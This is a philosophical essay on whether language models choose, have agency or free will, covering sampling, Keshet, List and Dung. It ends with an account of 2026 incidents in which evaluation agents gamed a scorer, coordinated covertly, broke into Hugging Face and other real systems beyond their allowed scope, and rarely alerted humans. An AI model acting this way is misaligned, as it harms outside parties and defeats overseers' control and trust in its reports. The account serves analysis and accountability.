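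In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ranging from simple addition to long calculations. Each model answered every problem ten times without help. They counted a model as needing a calculator for any problem it got wrong at least once. They then offered each model a calculator and recorded whether the model used it.

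The models' choices about whether to use a calculator failed to match their need for one on between 26.5% and 54% of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't use it on 39% of all the problems, while Qwen3-8B used it unnecessarily on 38.2%. Unnecessary use is hardly a failure, since plenty of people who can add use a calculator to be safe.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether it needed the calculator. In the two models they traced in detail, most of the mismatches were cases where the classifier predicted correctly but the model acted differently. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so this doesn't prove that the model "knew" it needed help. For arithmetic, for instance, the classifier might respond mainly to a problem's length and complexity.

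Writing out some reasoning first may help a model use such information. In a separate test on tasks that all required outside tools, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared two versions of a much larger Qwen model. The paper took the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version and 1.96 for the version that reasons before it acts. The small difference means the two mismatches were about equally common in the reasoning version, so both may still have occurred.

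Cheng and colleagues found a more direct remedy. They forced the model to use the calculator when their classifier predicted that it was needed and prevented it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.58% to 9.42%. The model therefore contained the information needed for a better choice. But the classifier now made that choice, so the model had no more control over what it did than before, although the researchers had more control over the model.

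## A language model that samples one answer from several

A language model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Suppose Nadia, the committee member, describes the motion to a model before the meeting and asks whether she should vote for it. It answers "Yes". She asks again in the same words, and it answers "No". The model could apparently give either answer, much as Nadia can raise her arm or leave it down. Whether it chose between them depends on what caused the answers to differ.

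### How sampling works

At each step the model scores every token that could come next. Suppose that only three are serious candidates, and that "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and "Perhaps" scores 0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*probability of a token = e^(its score / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score / T) for all the tokens*

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or the company picks. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the three tokens values of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probability of "Yes" is 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together.

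| Setting | Yes | No | Perhaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Temperature 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Temperature 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| Temperature 1, top two tokens only | 73% | 27% | 0% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.67 gives "Yes", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "No", and anything higher gives "Perhaps". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the candidates for the next position.

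A program usually calculates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who reuses the seed, the prompt and the settings should get the same answer, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. Nadia saw two answers because the seed had changed.

### A pistol wired to a random device

Genuine randomness would not give the model a two-way power in Steward's sense either. A pistol could have a lock that opens only if a radiation detector has clicked in the past second. Because nothing seems to determine exactly when an atom decays, the pistol might or might not fire when someone pulls the trigger, even if everything up to that moment is the same. As with the radium atom, having two possible outcomes isn't enough. The pistol doesn't settle whether it fires, and the lock only reduces its user's control.

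Randomness does not seem to amount to choice. If it did, raising the temperature would give a model more choice. But at a very high temperature, every token in the vocabulary would be almost equally likely, and it would be strange to say that the model was freest when it was outputting gibberish, like the imaginary program UNIFORM, which picks its tokens blindly.

However, something in the model may still resemble choosing. The detector's clicks don't depend on whether firing is a good idea, whereas the model's scores depend on what Nadia has told it. Suppose she adds that the motion would break the law, and the scores for "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" become 0, 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" falls from 67% to about 5%, and the probability of "No" rises from 24% to about 91%. The random draw plays no part in this change. If the system does anything like choosing, it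 does so in the computation that produces the scores.

Many current models also write out pages of reasoning before they answer, and the software samples every token. One unlucky draw can introduce an error, though later steps may correct it. Users can also run a model many times and keep the most common answer. If each run had a 67% chance of ending in "Yes" and a 24% chance of ending in "No", the most common answer in a hundred runs would almost certainly be "Yes", so the result would be nearly as predictable as if the software had always taken the top score.

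### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also denies that the random draw is a choice, but goes much further and argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
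4. Models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity, so they lack free will.
5. Therefore nobody can appropriately hold these models morally responsible.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and means something to her. If there were no dog, she would be mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people made it and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but nobody would call it mistaken. Keshet calls the woman's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

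The second requirement is easiest to see in promises. Someone who promises to help a friend move house understands the promise as their own. They can later tell whether they kept it and apologise if they did not.

Keshet defends the first premise by contrasting a man who deliberately deceives someone with a man who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. Only the deception expresses a commitment, though a bad one. But people also blame a driver who forgets to check a mirror, and forgetting hardly expresses a commitment. Keshet could reply that the driver is capable of committing to drive carefully, and that the premise requires only this capability.

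Because of the third premise, the argument doesn't depend on physics, including whether the draw is truly random. Keshet thinks free will consists in acting for reasons and owning what one does, and that it doesn't require an open future. A compatibilist can accept this premise, but the fourth is controversial.

### Do models only predict text?

Keshet's case for the fourth premise starts with training. Developers adjust a model to predict each next token in a huge amount of human writing. During this stage, the model always continues from the real text, never from its own output. Keshet concludes that the model learns statistical patterns without grasping meaning, and adds that sampling "is not used during training".

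This describes only the first stage of training for many current models. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which depends on sampling. For example, the model might produce several solutions to a programming problem. A test checks which ones work, and an algorithm makes solutions like those more likely. At this stage the model does continue from its own output, and training can reinforce a working solution even if no human ever wrote anything similar.

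This correction doesn't affect the other support for the fourth premise. Keshet cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them. Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously overcome this objection. An engineer could use rewards to tune a thermostat, and its readings would still mean something only to the people using it.

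Stevan Harnad, Keshet's other main authority, asked how symbols could acquire meaning if each is defined only by other symbols. This is a stronger objection to a model that has only processed text than to one that operates a computer. A model that runs a command, receives an error message and tries a different command gets feedback from the computer itself, in addition to what people have written about computers. Keshet answers a similar point about models that process images by saying that text still dominates their output and that they often describe things that aren't there. That is evidence that these models have a weak connection to the world, not that they have none.

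Researchers reconstructed a map of a maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal states, but they did not establish that the map guided the model's moves. If it did, it would differ from a thermometer reading, because the model would be using it whether or not any person interpreted it. Keshet could answer that the map still wouldn't mean anything *to the model*. But Keshet leaves open how intrinsic intentionality arises and allows that it may be physical, so it is hard to say what the map would lack.

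The claim that models can't regard their actions as their own has a similar problem. Keshet points out that a model may say that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, with no capacity to reconcile the two. If someone showed a current model both answers and asked it to reconcile them, it would probably make a reasonable attempt. Keshet would call this a simulation of reasoning. But inconsistent answers are weak evidence that a model lacks commitment if consistent answers wouldn't count as evidence that it has any.

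A lack of memory is a better reason for doubt. If a chatbot starts every conversation afresh, nothing it does in one conversation depends on what it agreed to do in an earlier one, so it is hard to see how it could keep a promise. Some products save information between conversations, so this is a limitation of particular systems, not of transformers in general.

### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is much more open to the idea of free will in machines. List proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

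- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List explains the third condition with an example much like Nadia's vote. Someone intends to vote "yes", and their arm goes up. The intention makes the difference if the arm would have stayed down without it, and would also have gone up with it in other, similar circumstances. The exact pattern of activity in the person's brain meets the first requirement less well. If that pattern had not occurred, a slightly different one might have carried the same intention, and the arm would still have gone up. The intention is therefore the better explanation, even though it exists only because of what the neurons do.

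List applies the same reasoning to software. On this reasoning, a system has causal control if the best explanation of what it does refers to its goals and its picture of the world, rather than always to the details of the algorithm.

List also uses this focus on the level of the agent to find alternatives in a deterministic machine. Suppose that a thousand exact states of a computer all fit the description "the system aims to give Nadia good advice and is considering the motion". Each state leads to only one answer, but 700 of them lead to "Yes" and 300 to "No", so both answers are possible given the description alone. List thinks this is the kind of possibility that matters for free will, because beliefs, goals and choices appear only in descriptions of that kind.

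On this view, the temperature setting is irrelevant. A model that always picks the highest-scoring option could still have alternatives, even though its choice is predictable. List, for example, dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants. List still chooses the drink, even though friends can predict the order.

Alternatives of this sort are easy to find, though. The description "someone has tossed a coin" leaves heads and tails open, although the coin's exact speed and spin may already have determined the result. So the second condition excludes very little unless something has already met the first. List more or less accepts this, arguing that explaining behaviour by an agent's goals already assumes that the agent had options and evaluated them. Steward would object that List has only described a fixed outcome in less detail. That is correct as a point about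 physics, but people are rarely talking about physics when they say that someone could have done otherwise.

### What would exclude a thermostat?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining something by its beliefs and goals. One assumes that the thing has certain beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. This works for a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 20°C, "believes" that it is colder and therefore turns on the heating.

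For Dennett, anything that people can usefully predict in this way, and in enough detail, has beliefs and desires by definition. List finds this too dependent on the observer. He treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

List excludes the thermostat because a mechanical explanation covers everything it does and is arguably simpler. To count as having free will, a system must be *clearly* easier to explain as an agent that makes choices. He excludes chess computers for the same reason, since we can describe them without mentioning goals, as following a rule that assigns a next move to each position.

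The thermostat is a convincing case, but the chess computer is much less convincing. Nobody could write out the move for every position, and someone playing against the computer will do better by assuming it is trying to take their queen. List concedes that if we have to refer to the program's goal to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the goal. If such a rule does count as an adequate explanation, language models have one too, since each is a function from text to scores followed by a random draw. It would therefore be hard to exclude the chess computer on these grounds and still admit the model.

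*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that the three conditions amount only to "functional autonomy". It says that real free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and therefore consciousness. It warns that List's lower standard would let developers say that the system made the decision, not them. This is a realistic worry about developers but a weaker objection to List, who says that responsibility takes more than free will. Great apes, for example, probably meet the three conditions, but nobody puts them on trial. And a developer who blames the system still decided to release it, just as the officer decided to launch the munition.

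### Do present systems already have free will?

List doesn't claim that any current system meets his three conditions for free will, but Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, does. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's drones. He concluded that both meet the conditions, and that to understand and predict the latest AI agents "we need to assume they have free will".

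Spitenik is invented, so it can show only what the conditions would imply about such a drone. Voyager is better evidence, because it uses a language model to propose its own tasks and write programs for carrying them out, and it keeps the programs that work. Someone watching it collect wood could predict its next steps by assuming that it wants a better tool. They would have to assume only that Voyager has goals and chooses how to pursue them. Calling this "free will" adds something only for people who already accept List's definition. Voyager's developers may not need to assume even goals and choices, because they can read the instructions that tell it to look for new things to do.

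Martela uses the term "functional free will". List would drop "functional" because it suggests an inferior version of what people have in full. Martela also thinks responsibility may move from developers to AI agents, but agrees that free will alone isn't enough for moral responsibility.

*The Embodied Hijack* argues that the intentional stance also requires a stable underlying system, because the stance doesn't give reliable predictions without one. Sampling could undermine that stability. If a friend told Nadia to vote for the motion on two days out of three, and against it on most of the others, she would doubt that the friend had a view. But people ascribe beliefs on the basis of long-term patterns. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, and therefore presumably believes that eating meat is wrong. Similarly,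 a model could advise against breaking the law every time, even if sampling led it to phrase the advice in a hundred ways.

### Agency in degrees

It may be a mistake to look for a single line between thermostats and people. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that demanding definitions of agency exclude every machine and loose ones include all AI systems, so neither kind can be used to describe how one machine differs from another.

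Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile with five dimensions. The last column below applies them to a chatbot that only outputs text.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | A text-only chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many different situations | Some, since it helps to treat it as aiming to predict text accurately |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world | Lacking, since it waits for a prompt |
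| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Lacking, since people have to act on its output |
| Planning | Pursuing goals over a long period | Very limited if nothing carries over between conversations |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on them as reasons | Doubtful, since even intelligent animals only perhaps qualify |

Dung treats goal-directedness as the most basic dimension of agency. Dung says a robot that picked all its movements at random would not be an agent, because it would have no goals. This holds even though the robot might seem to score well on autonomy and efficacy, since it would start moving by itself and could knock things over without help. So randomness contributes nothing to agency on this account either.

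Oddly, a model's efficacy score can rise without any change in the model, as when a company lets a chatbot run commands on a computer. Efficacy therefore seems to measure something like opportunity, which Ben the swimmer lost when someone tied him to a chair. Dung accepts a similar result for people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes. They have less agency on this dimension but still score high on all the others.

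Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems that learn by reinforcement are agents, and that systems that learn only from correct examples are not. Both kinds learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but Butlin explains that reinforcement learning is also sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning its usefulness for achieving something later. For example, a model gains nothing from the act of asking Nadia what the motion says, but training that rewards good advice at the end of a conversation can teach the model to ask, because her reply makes better advice possible.

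This real difference between two ways of learning counts against treating every language model as a mere text predictor, but it is less clear that it separates agents from everything else. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers call the products of reinforcement learning "agents" for no deep reason, and that the name leads people to expect them to plan. Engineers can also train a second model to copy the outputs of one that learned by reinforcement. A perfect copy would behave identically to the original, so it would be odd if only the original were an agent.

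Chai and Railton (2025) assess agency on seven dimensions in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. On this account, a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A sponge larva has a little, because it swims towards light and finds a place to settle. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A speck of dust might follow the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but only because draughts blew it there.

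Chai and Railton say that most current AI systems are still essentially token predictors, though with some new abilities. They distinguish chatbots that only respond to prompts from agents that can, for instance, check film times, read reviews and buy a cinema ticket without instructions for each step. Even these agents mostly get their final goals from people and set only the smaller goals along the way.

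Some philosophers regard this as the decisive difference between AI agents and people. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a Montreal symposium, summarises several talks that mention it. In one, Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals also come partly from biology and upbringing. That is fair, but people can question the goals they were brought up with, as when a soldier's son becomes a pacifist. Whether an agent can give up a goal for a reason probably matters more than where the goal came from.

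Graded accounts describe machines better than a yes-or-no test does, but they are weaker when the decision itself is yes-or-no. A court has to decide whether a defendant is responsible at all before it can ask how responsible, and a profile of five or seven scores doesn't include a threshold for responsibility.

### Agency as something people grant

All of these views say agency depends on what a thing can do. On another view, it depends on how people treat the thing. One version counts anything as an agent if it makes enough difference to people's activities, regardless of what happens inside it. If a family rolls a die to decide who washes up, the die is an agent for as long as they accept the result. The sampling software could then be an agent too, which makes the word "agent" nearly useless for distinguishing chance from control.

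A more plausible version starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes people take toward one another. In the participant stance, they treat someone as answerable, so they can resent what the person did and expect an apology. In the objective stance, they treat the person as something to manage or work around. One might say that being a responsible agent is just being someone whom a community properly treats as answerable.

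Much then depends on the word "properly". Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children and hanged some of the pigs. If practice alone determined who is responsible, those pigs were responsible. A defender can reply that the practice's own standards excuse anyone who can't understand what they did, and that the courts misapplied those standards. That seems right, but it makes inner capacities important again.

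Practices can have serious effects even when they don't resolve any questions about machines. At the Montreal symposium, Alexis Morin-Martel described "agentic distrust". As chatbots become harder to tell apart from people, someone who suspects that they are talking to a machine may stop treating the other party as answerable, which wrongs the other party if it is a person.

### What evidence would help

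In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong separates the question of whether a system is an agent from whether a particular piece of its behaviour is something it does or something that happens to it. Philosophers usually assume that healthy adults are agents and go straight to the second question. They can't assume this of a language model, so they need to ask whether it is an agent before asking whether one random draw was a choice. Wong also distinguishes evidence about the mechanisms that make action possible, which a physiologist looks for, from evidence about behaviour, which is all a field biologist has when meeting an unknown species.

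Testing List's condition of causal control requires intervening inside the model, as a physiologist would in a body. Researchers could look for an internal state that seems to represent the model's goal, change it, and see whether the model pursues the new goal across many different tasks. They could also make small internal changes that leave the goal intact, which should have little effect on what the model does. If they never found such a state, and low-level explanations always worked better, the model would lack free will by List's standard.

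Some of Dung's dimensions suit behavioural tests. In a classic experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food, and researchers then make the food unpleasant. A rat that then presses less, before the lever has delivered any more food, seems to be acting on what it expects to get, while a rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. Researchers could test AI agents in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B behaved somewhat like the rat that keeps pressing when it fetched keys that opened nothing, although it may just have failed to work out that they were useless.

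Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning is special by training two networks of the same design, one by reinforcement and the other on examples, and searching both for signs of planning. If they found planning equally in both, the result would support the LessWrong post's doubts. Butlin could still say that the two kinds of training selected for different things, but that difference would no longer explain much about what the networks do.

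These experiments would have less effect on the dispute between Keshet and List. A model that kept its commitments for months, even when a new prompt made breaking them easier, would weaken Keshet's claim that models never own their actions. But Keshet doesn't identify any observation that would show intrinsic intentionality in a machine, and it isn't obvious what one would look like. People don't directly observe it in each other either. They assume others have it, partly because others behave like them and partly because others are made like them, and only the first reason could apply to a language model.

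## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could hack. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know they were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

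An AI agent of this kind is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and keep working for hours or days without further instructions. These systems' actions in July are better evidence about whether they are agents in the philosophical sense than a chatbot's answers are.

### What the agents had to do, and what they did

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

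Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, it had to use one particular weakness in the program and would fail if it used any other route. According to the broadcaster KQED, the models were told to hack, but were not told to go outside the test environment.

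An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all used the same internal service, and some found that they could leave each other messages there. In the first message on what became the main board, an agent asked for ideas about an impossible task. By 13 July, five days later, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

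Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. They held back from submitting these flags because they had read a paper about the exercises and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores immediately.

Hundreds of agents worked together to find ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. Some thought that private data at Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one agent found a way in, others copied it, and by the afternoon the attack accounted for most of the traffic on the board. Many agents stopped running at the same moment that night, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's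 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The investigators had an AI system classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. Of these agents, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or get access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wrote about helping other agents. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

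The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on what happened. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most far too long to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model also ran about 5% of the attacking agents, and its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An unreleased research model ran the other 95%, and the investigators could not question it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. Some commenters on LessWrong's copy concluded that nobody should call it independent, which seems too harsh given how many of its findings embarrass OpenAI. The report does leave out how training produced the behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope.

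### Was the opening instruction a trigger?

No agent would have attacked anyone if OpenAI had not started the runs, so the opening instruction was at least part of the trigger, in the broad sense of the word. But a working pistol can only fire once its trigger is fully pulled, whereas OpenAI gave ExploitGym tasks to tens of thousands of agents and only about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The instruction also forbade the kind of shortcuts those agents were looking for.

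The differences between agents don't show that any of them had a two-way power. Some had tasks they could complete, some never came across the message board, and random sampling would make even two agents with the same task act differently. Thousands of pistols with slightly different wear would also behave differently if someone dropped them all.

The agents were more like the munition over the valley than the pistol. Starting the runs, like launching the munition, only removed a mask. But the munition's engineers had decided what would set it off, while the agents supplied many of the later triggers themselves. When one agent posted a discovery, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

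OpenAI could have stopped its agents on any of those days, whereas a shooter can't call back a bullet. But it wasn't watching them closely enough to do so. It therefore lost the control that a user has over a tool, whether or not the agents had any control of their own.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. Each model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Each model worked alone, and the incidents took place over seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours each.

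Anthropic had already described three of these incidents in July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It then considered them closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now also blamed the models' biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a readiness to cause harm in order to finish a task).

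Part of the evidence came from an experiment that closely resembles Fischer and Ravizza's test for reasons-responsiveness. Anthropic's researchers restarted the same model from a point in the record, edited the evidence it was shown, and checked whether it behaved differently.

| Model | What it did originally | What it did in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 systems installed, while writing that everything was simulated | Carried on despite clearer signs that the systems were real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
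| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it | Attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it |
| An internal research model | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped | Continued the attack in most cases |

(The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied it as closely.)

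Mythos 5 resembles Fred, who would leave his house only if it were on fire. Some reason would stop it, but many weaker reasons that ought to be enough do not. Opus 4.7 does better because it responds to a lack of permission, which is the most important reason here. The internal model decided to stop, but the reruns make that decision less impressive. Anthropic suspects that it was luck, which would make it more like the novice archer's hit than the expert's.

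The same doubt applies to the agents at OpenAI that held back. One refused to join the attack, calling it "malicious activity". It may have been consistently more scrupulous than the others, or it might have joined the attack in nine out of ten reruns. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company had closed off access to the research model.

### Ends that people impose

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) offers a way to explain purposeful behaviour in AI systems without treating them as agents in their own right. For Aristotle, a natural thing has its own source of change, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak, but an artefact does not. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. The people who make and use the bed give it its end, which is to be slept on. Fourie argues that AI systems are complicated artefacts whose ends come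 from design, training and use.

An instrumental goal is a goal that a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Fourie explains such goals using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If there is going to be a house, there must be bricks or something like them, even though nothing about bricks requires them to form a house. Similarly, a system that has to achieve an end over a long period in a particular environment needs certain means, even if no designer thought of them. Other unwanted behaviour arises by accident, when separate chains of causes meet. In Fourie's example, someone goes to the market for vegetables and happens to run into a person who owes them money.

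Much of this fits what happened in July. People gave the agents the goal of passing a test, and gave some of them the means to keep trying for days. If nobody can pass a test honestly, passing it requires cheating. Fourie also expects goals from different sources to conflict, and here the goal of getting a good score conflicted with the instruction to use only one route. The impossible tasks, the shared service and the thousands of simultaneous runs came together by accident in Aristotle's sense, because nobody had combined them to carry out an attack.

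The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face. They already had flags that would have given them full marks, and the attack does not seem to have taught them anything useful about the scorer. They attacked because they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. An explanation of the attack therefore has to include what the agents took to be true, as well as the goal people had given them. People normally explain an agent's actions this way. Fourie regards talk of an AI system's goals as a functional description, which may be right, but the explanation works equally well if it is.

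Fourie's account also doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result might "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut said no but fairness said yes, and it appears to have gone ahead. Doing so did not serve the end set by its task. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so Fourie could answer that people had imposed this end too. But if the cheating, the sacrifices and the refusals are each explained by a different imposed end, the account fits anything an agent does and predicts very little.

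The example of the bed raises a further difficulty. A burning bed behaves as wood does, but the agents at Hugging Face were using skills and persistence that training had given them, so they behaved as AI agents and not merely as hardware. The attack was less like a bed catching fire than like a pistol going off when something brushes its trigger, because the harm came from the parts that people had built to work. Fourie would probably accept this, since the article concludes that such tendencies are features for people to manage, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans, rather than bugs they can remove.

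### Faulty equipment, a clever animal or a wrongdoer?

The simplest reading of these incidents is that faulty conditions triggered a technical capacity. The developers wanted models that could hack, turned off the usual safeguards to test for this, and then failed to contain the models. This reading is useful to an engineer who wants to prevent another attack. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. One LessWrong commenter thinks developers should retire ExploitGym because impossible tasks so reliably produce cheating.

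Faulty conditions explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but they don't explain well why the agents went there. Predicting what they would do next required knowing their goals. When one method of fooling the scorer failed, they tried another, and they divided up the work and warned each other against experiments that had gone wrong. One agent that coordinated many others sent agents to find out whether Hugging Face could lead to the programs it had to break into, and it seemed to lose interest when they found no connection. The rat similarly stops pressing the lever once the food is unpleasant, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. If List is right that a system is an agent when treating it as one is clearly the easier way to explain what it does, the case for calling these systems agents is much stronger than it is for a chess computer.

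Perhaps the agents were goal-directed but not responsible, like a dog that learns to open a fridge. This fits most of the findings, but unlike a dog, the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' misgivings rarely changed what they did, but this does not excuse them, since people are blamed for doing what they know is wrong. An inability to act on moral reasons would excuse them, but the evidence for that is mixed. One agent refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, although it went on exploring the machines. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be manipulative, even though this agent had itself found the way into Hugging Face. Moral reasons made some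 difference to these agents, but in an inconsistent and rather strange way. Investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

For agency of this sort to be enough for responsibility one day, refusals would have to be much more reliable, so that an agent that declined once would decline in most reruns. The agent would also have to be able to answer for what it did. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. The internal research model was more willing to acknowledge its biased reasoning. Finally, whatever is held responsible would have to last long enough to answer for its actions. The agent that kept its promise was a single run, so it would have had no later occasion to stand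 by the promise or regret it, and this is part of what Keshet means by commitment.

OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This is how people treat dangerous equipment rather than someone who owes them an explanation, and on present evidence it seems appropriate. In a simulated version of one incident, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement is welcome but not yet a sign of responsibility, since design changes can also make equipment safer, as a better trigger does for a pistol.

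### Who answers for the harm

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The state also says OpenAI refused to give it full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

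OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A public-interest law nonprofit has also sued the company over the attack, Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. California sued only a few weeks ago, and its claims are still allegations.

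According to the complaint, the models do not behave predictably, yet the attack was foreseeable. These claims are compatible because someone can foresee a kind of harm without predicting the details. Most worries about responsibility gaps can be answered the same way.

OpenAI had several warnings. By 26 June, agents were leaving each other messages on the shared service, and that day one gained administrator access to it. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the service and let the experiments restart on 7 July. The company has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

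In OpenAI's favour, even experts did not expect what followed. One of the investigators wrote in a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had imagined agents occasionally coming across each other's files, not 1,200 of them forming large teams. But a court would probably ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would get out and harm someone, which requires much less foresight. The state may find it harder to prove a public nuisance, because that involves rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and the agents attacked one company.

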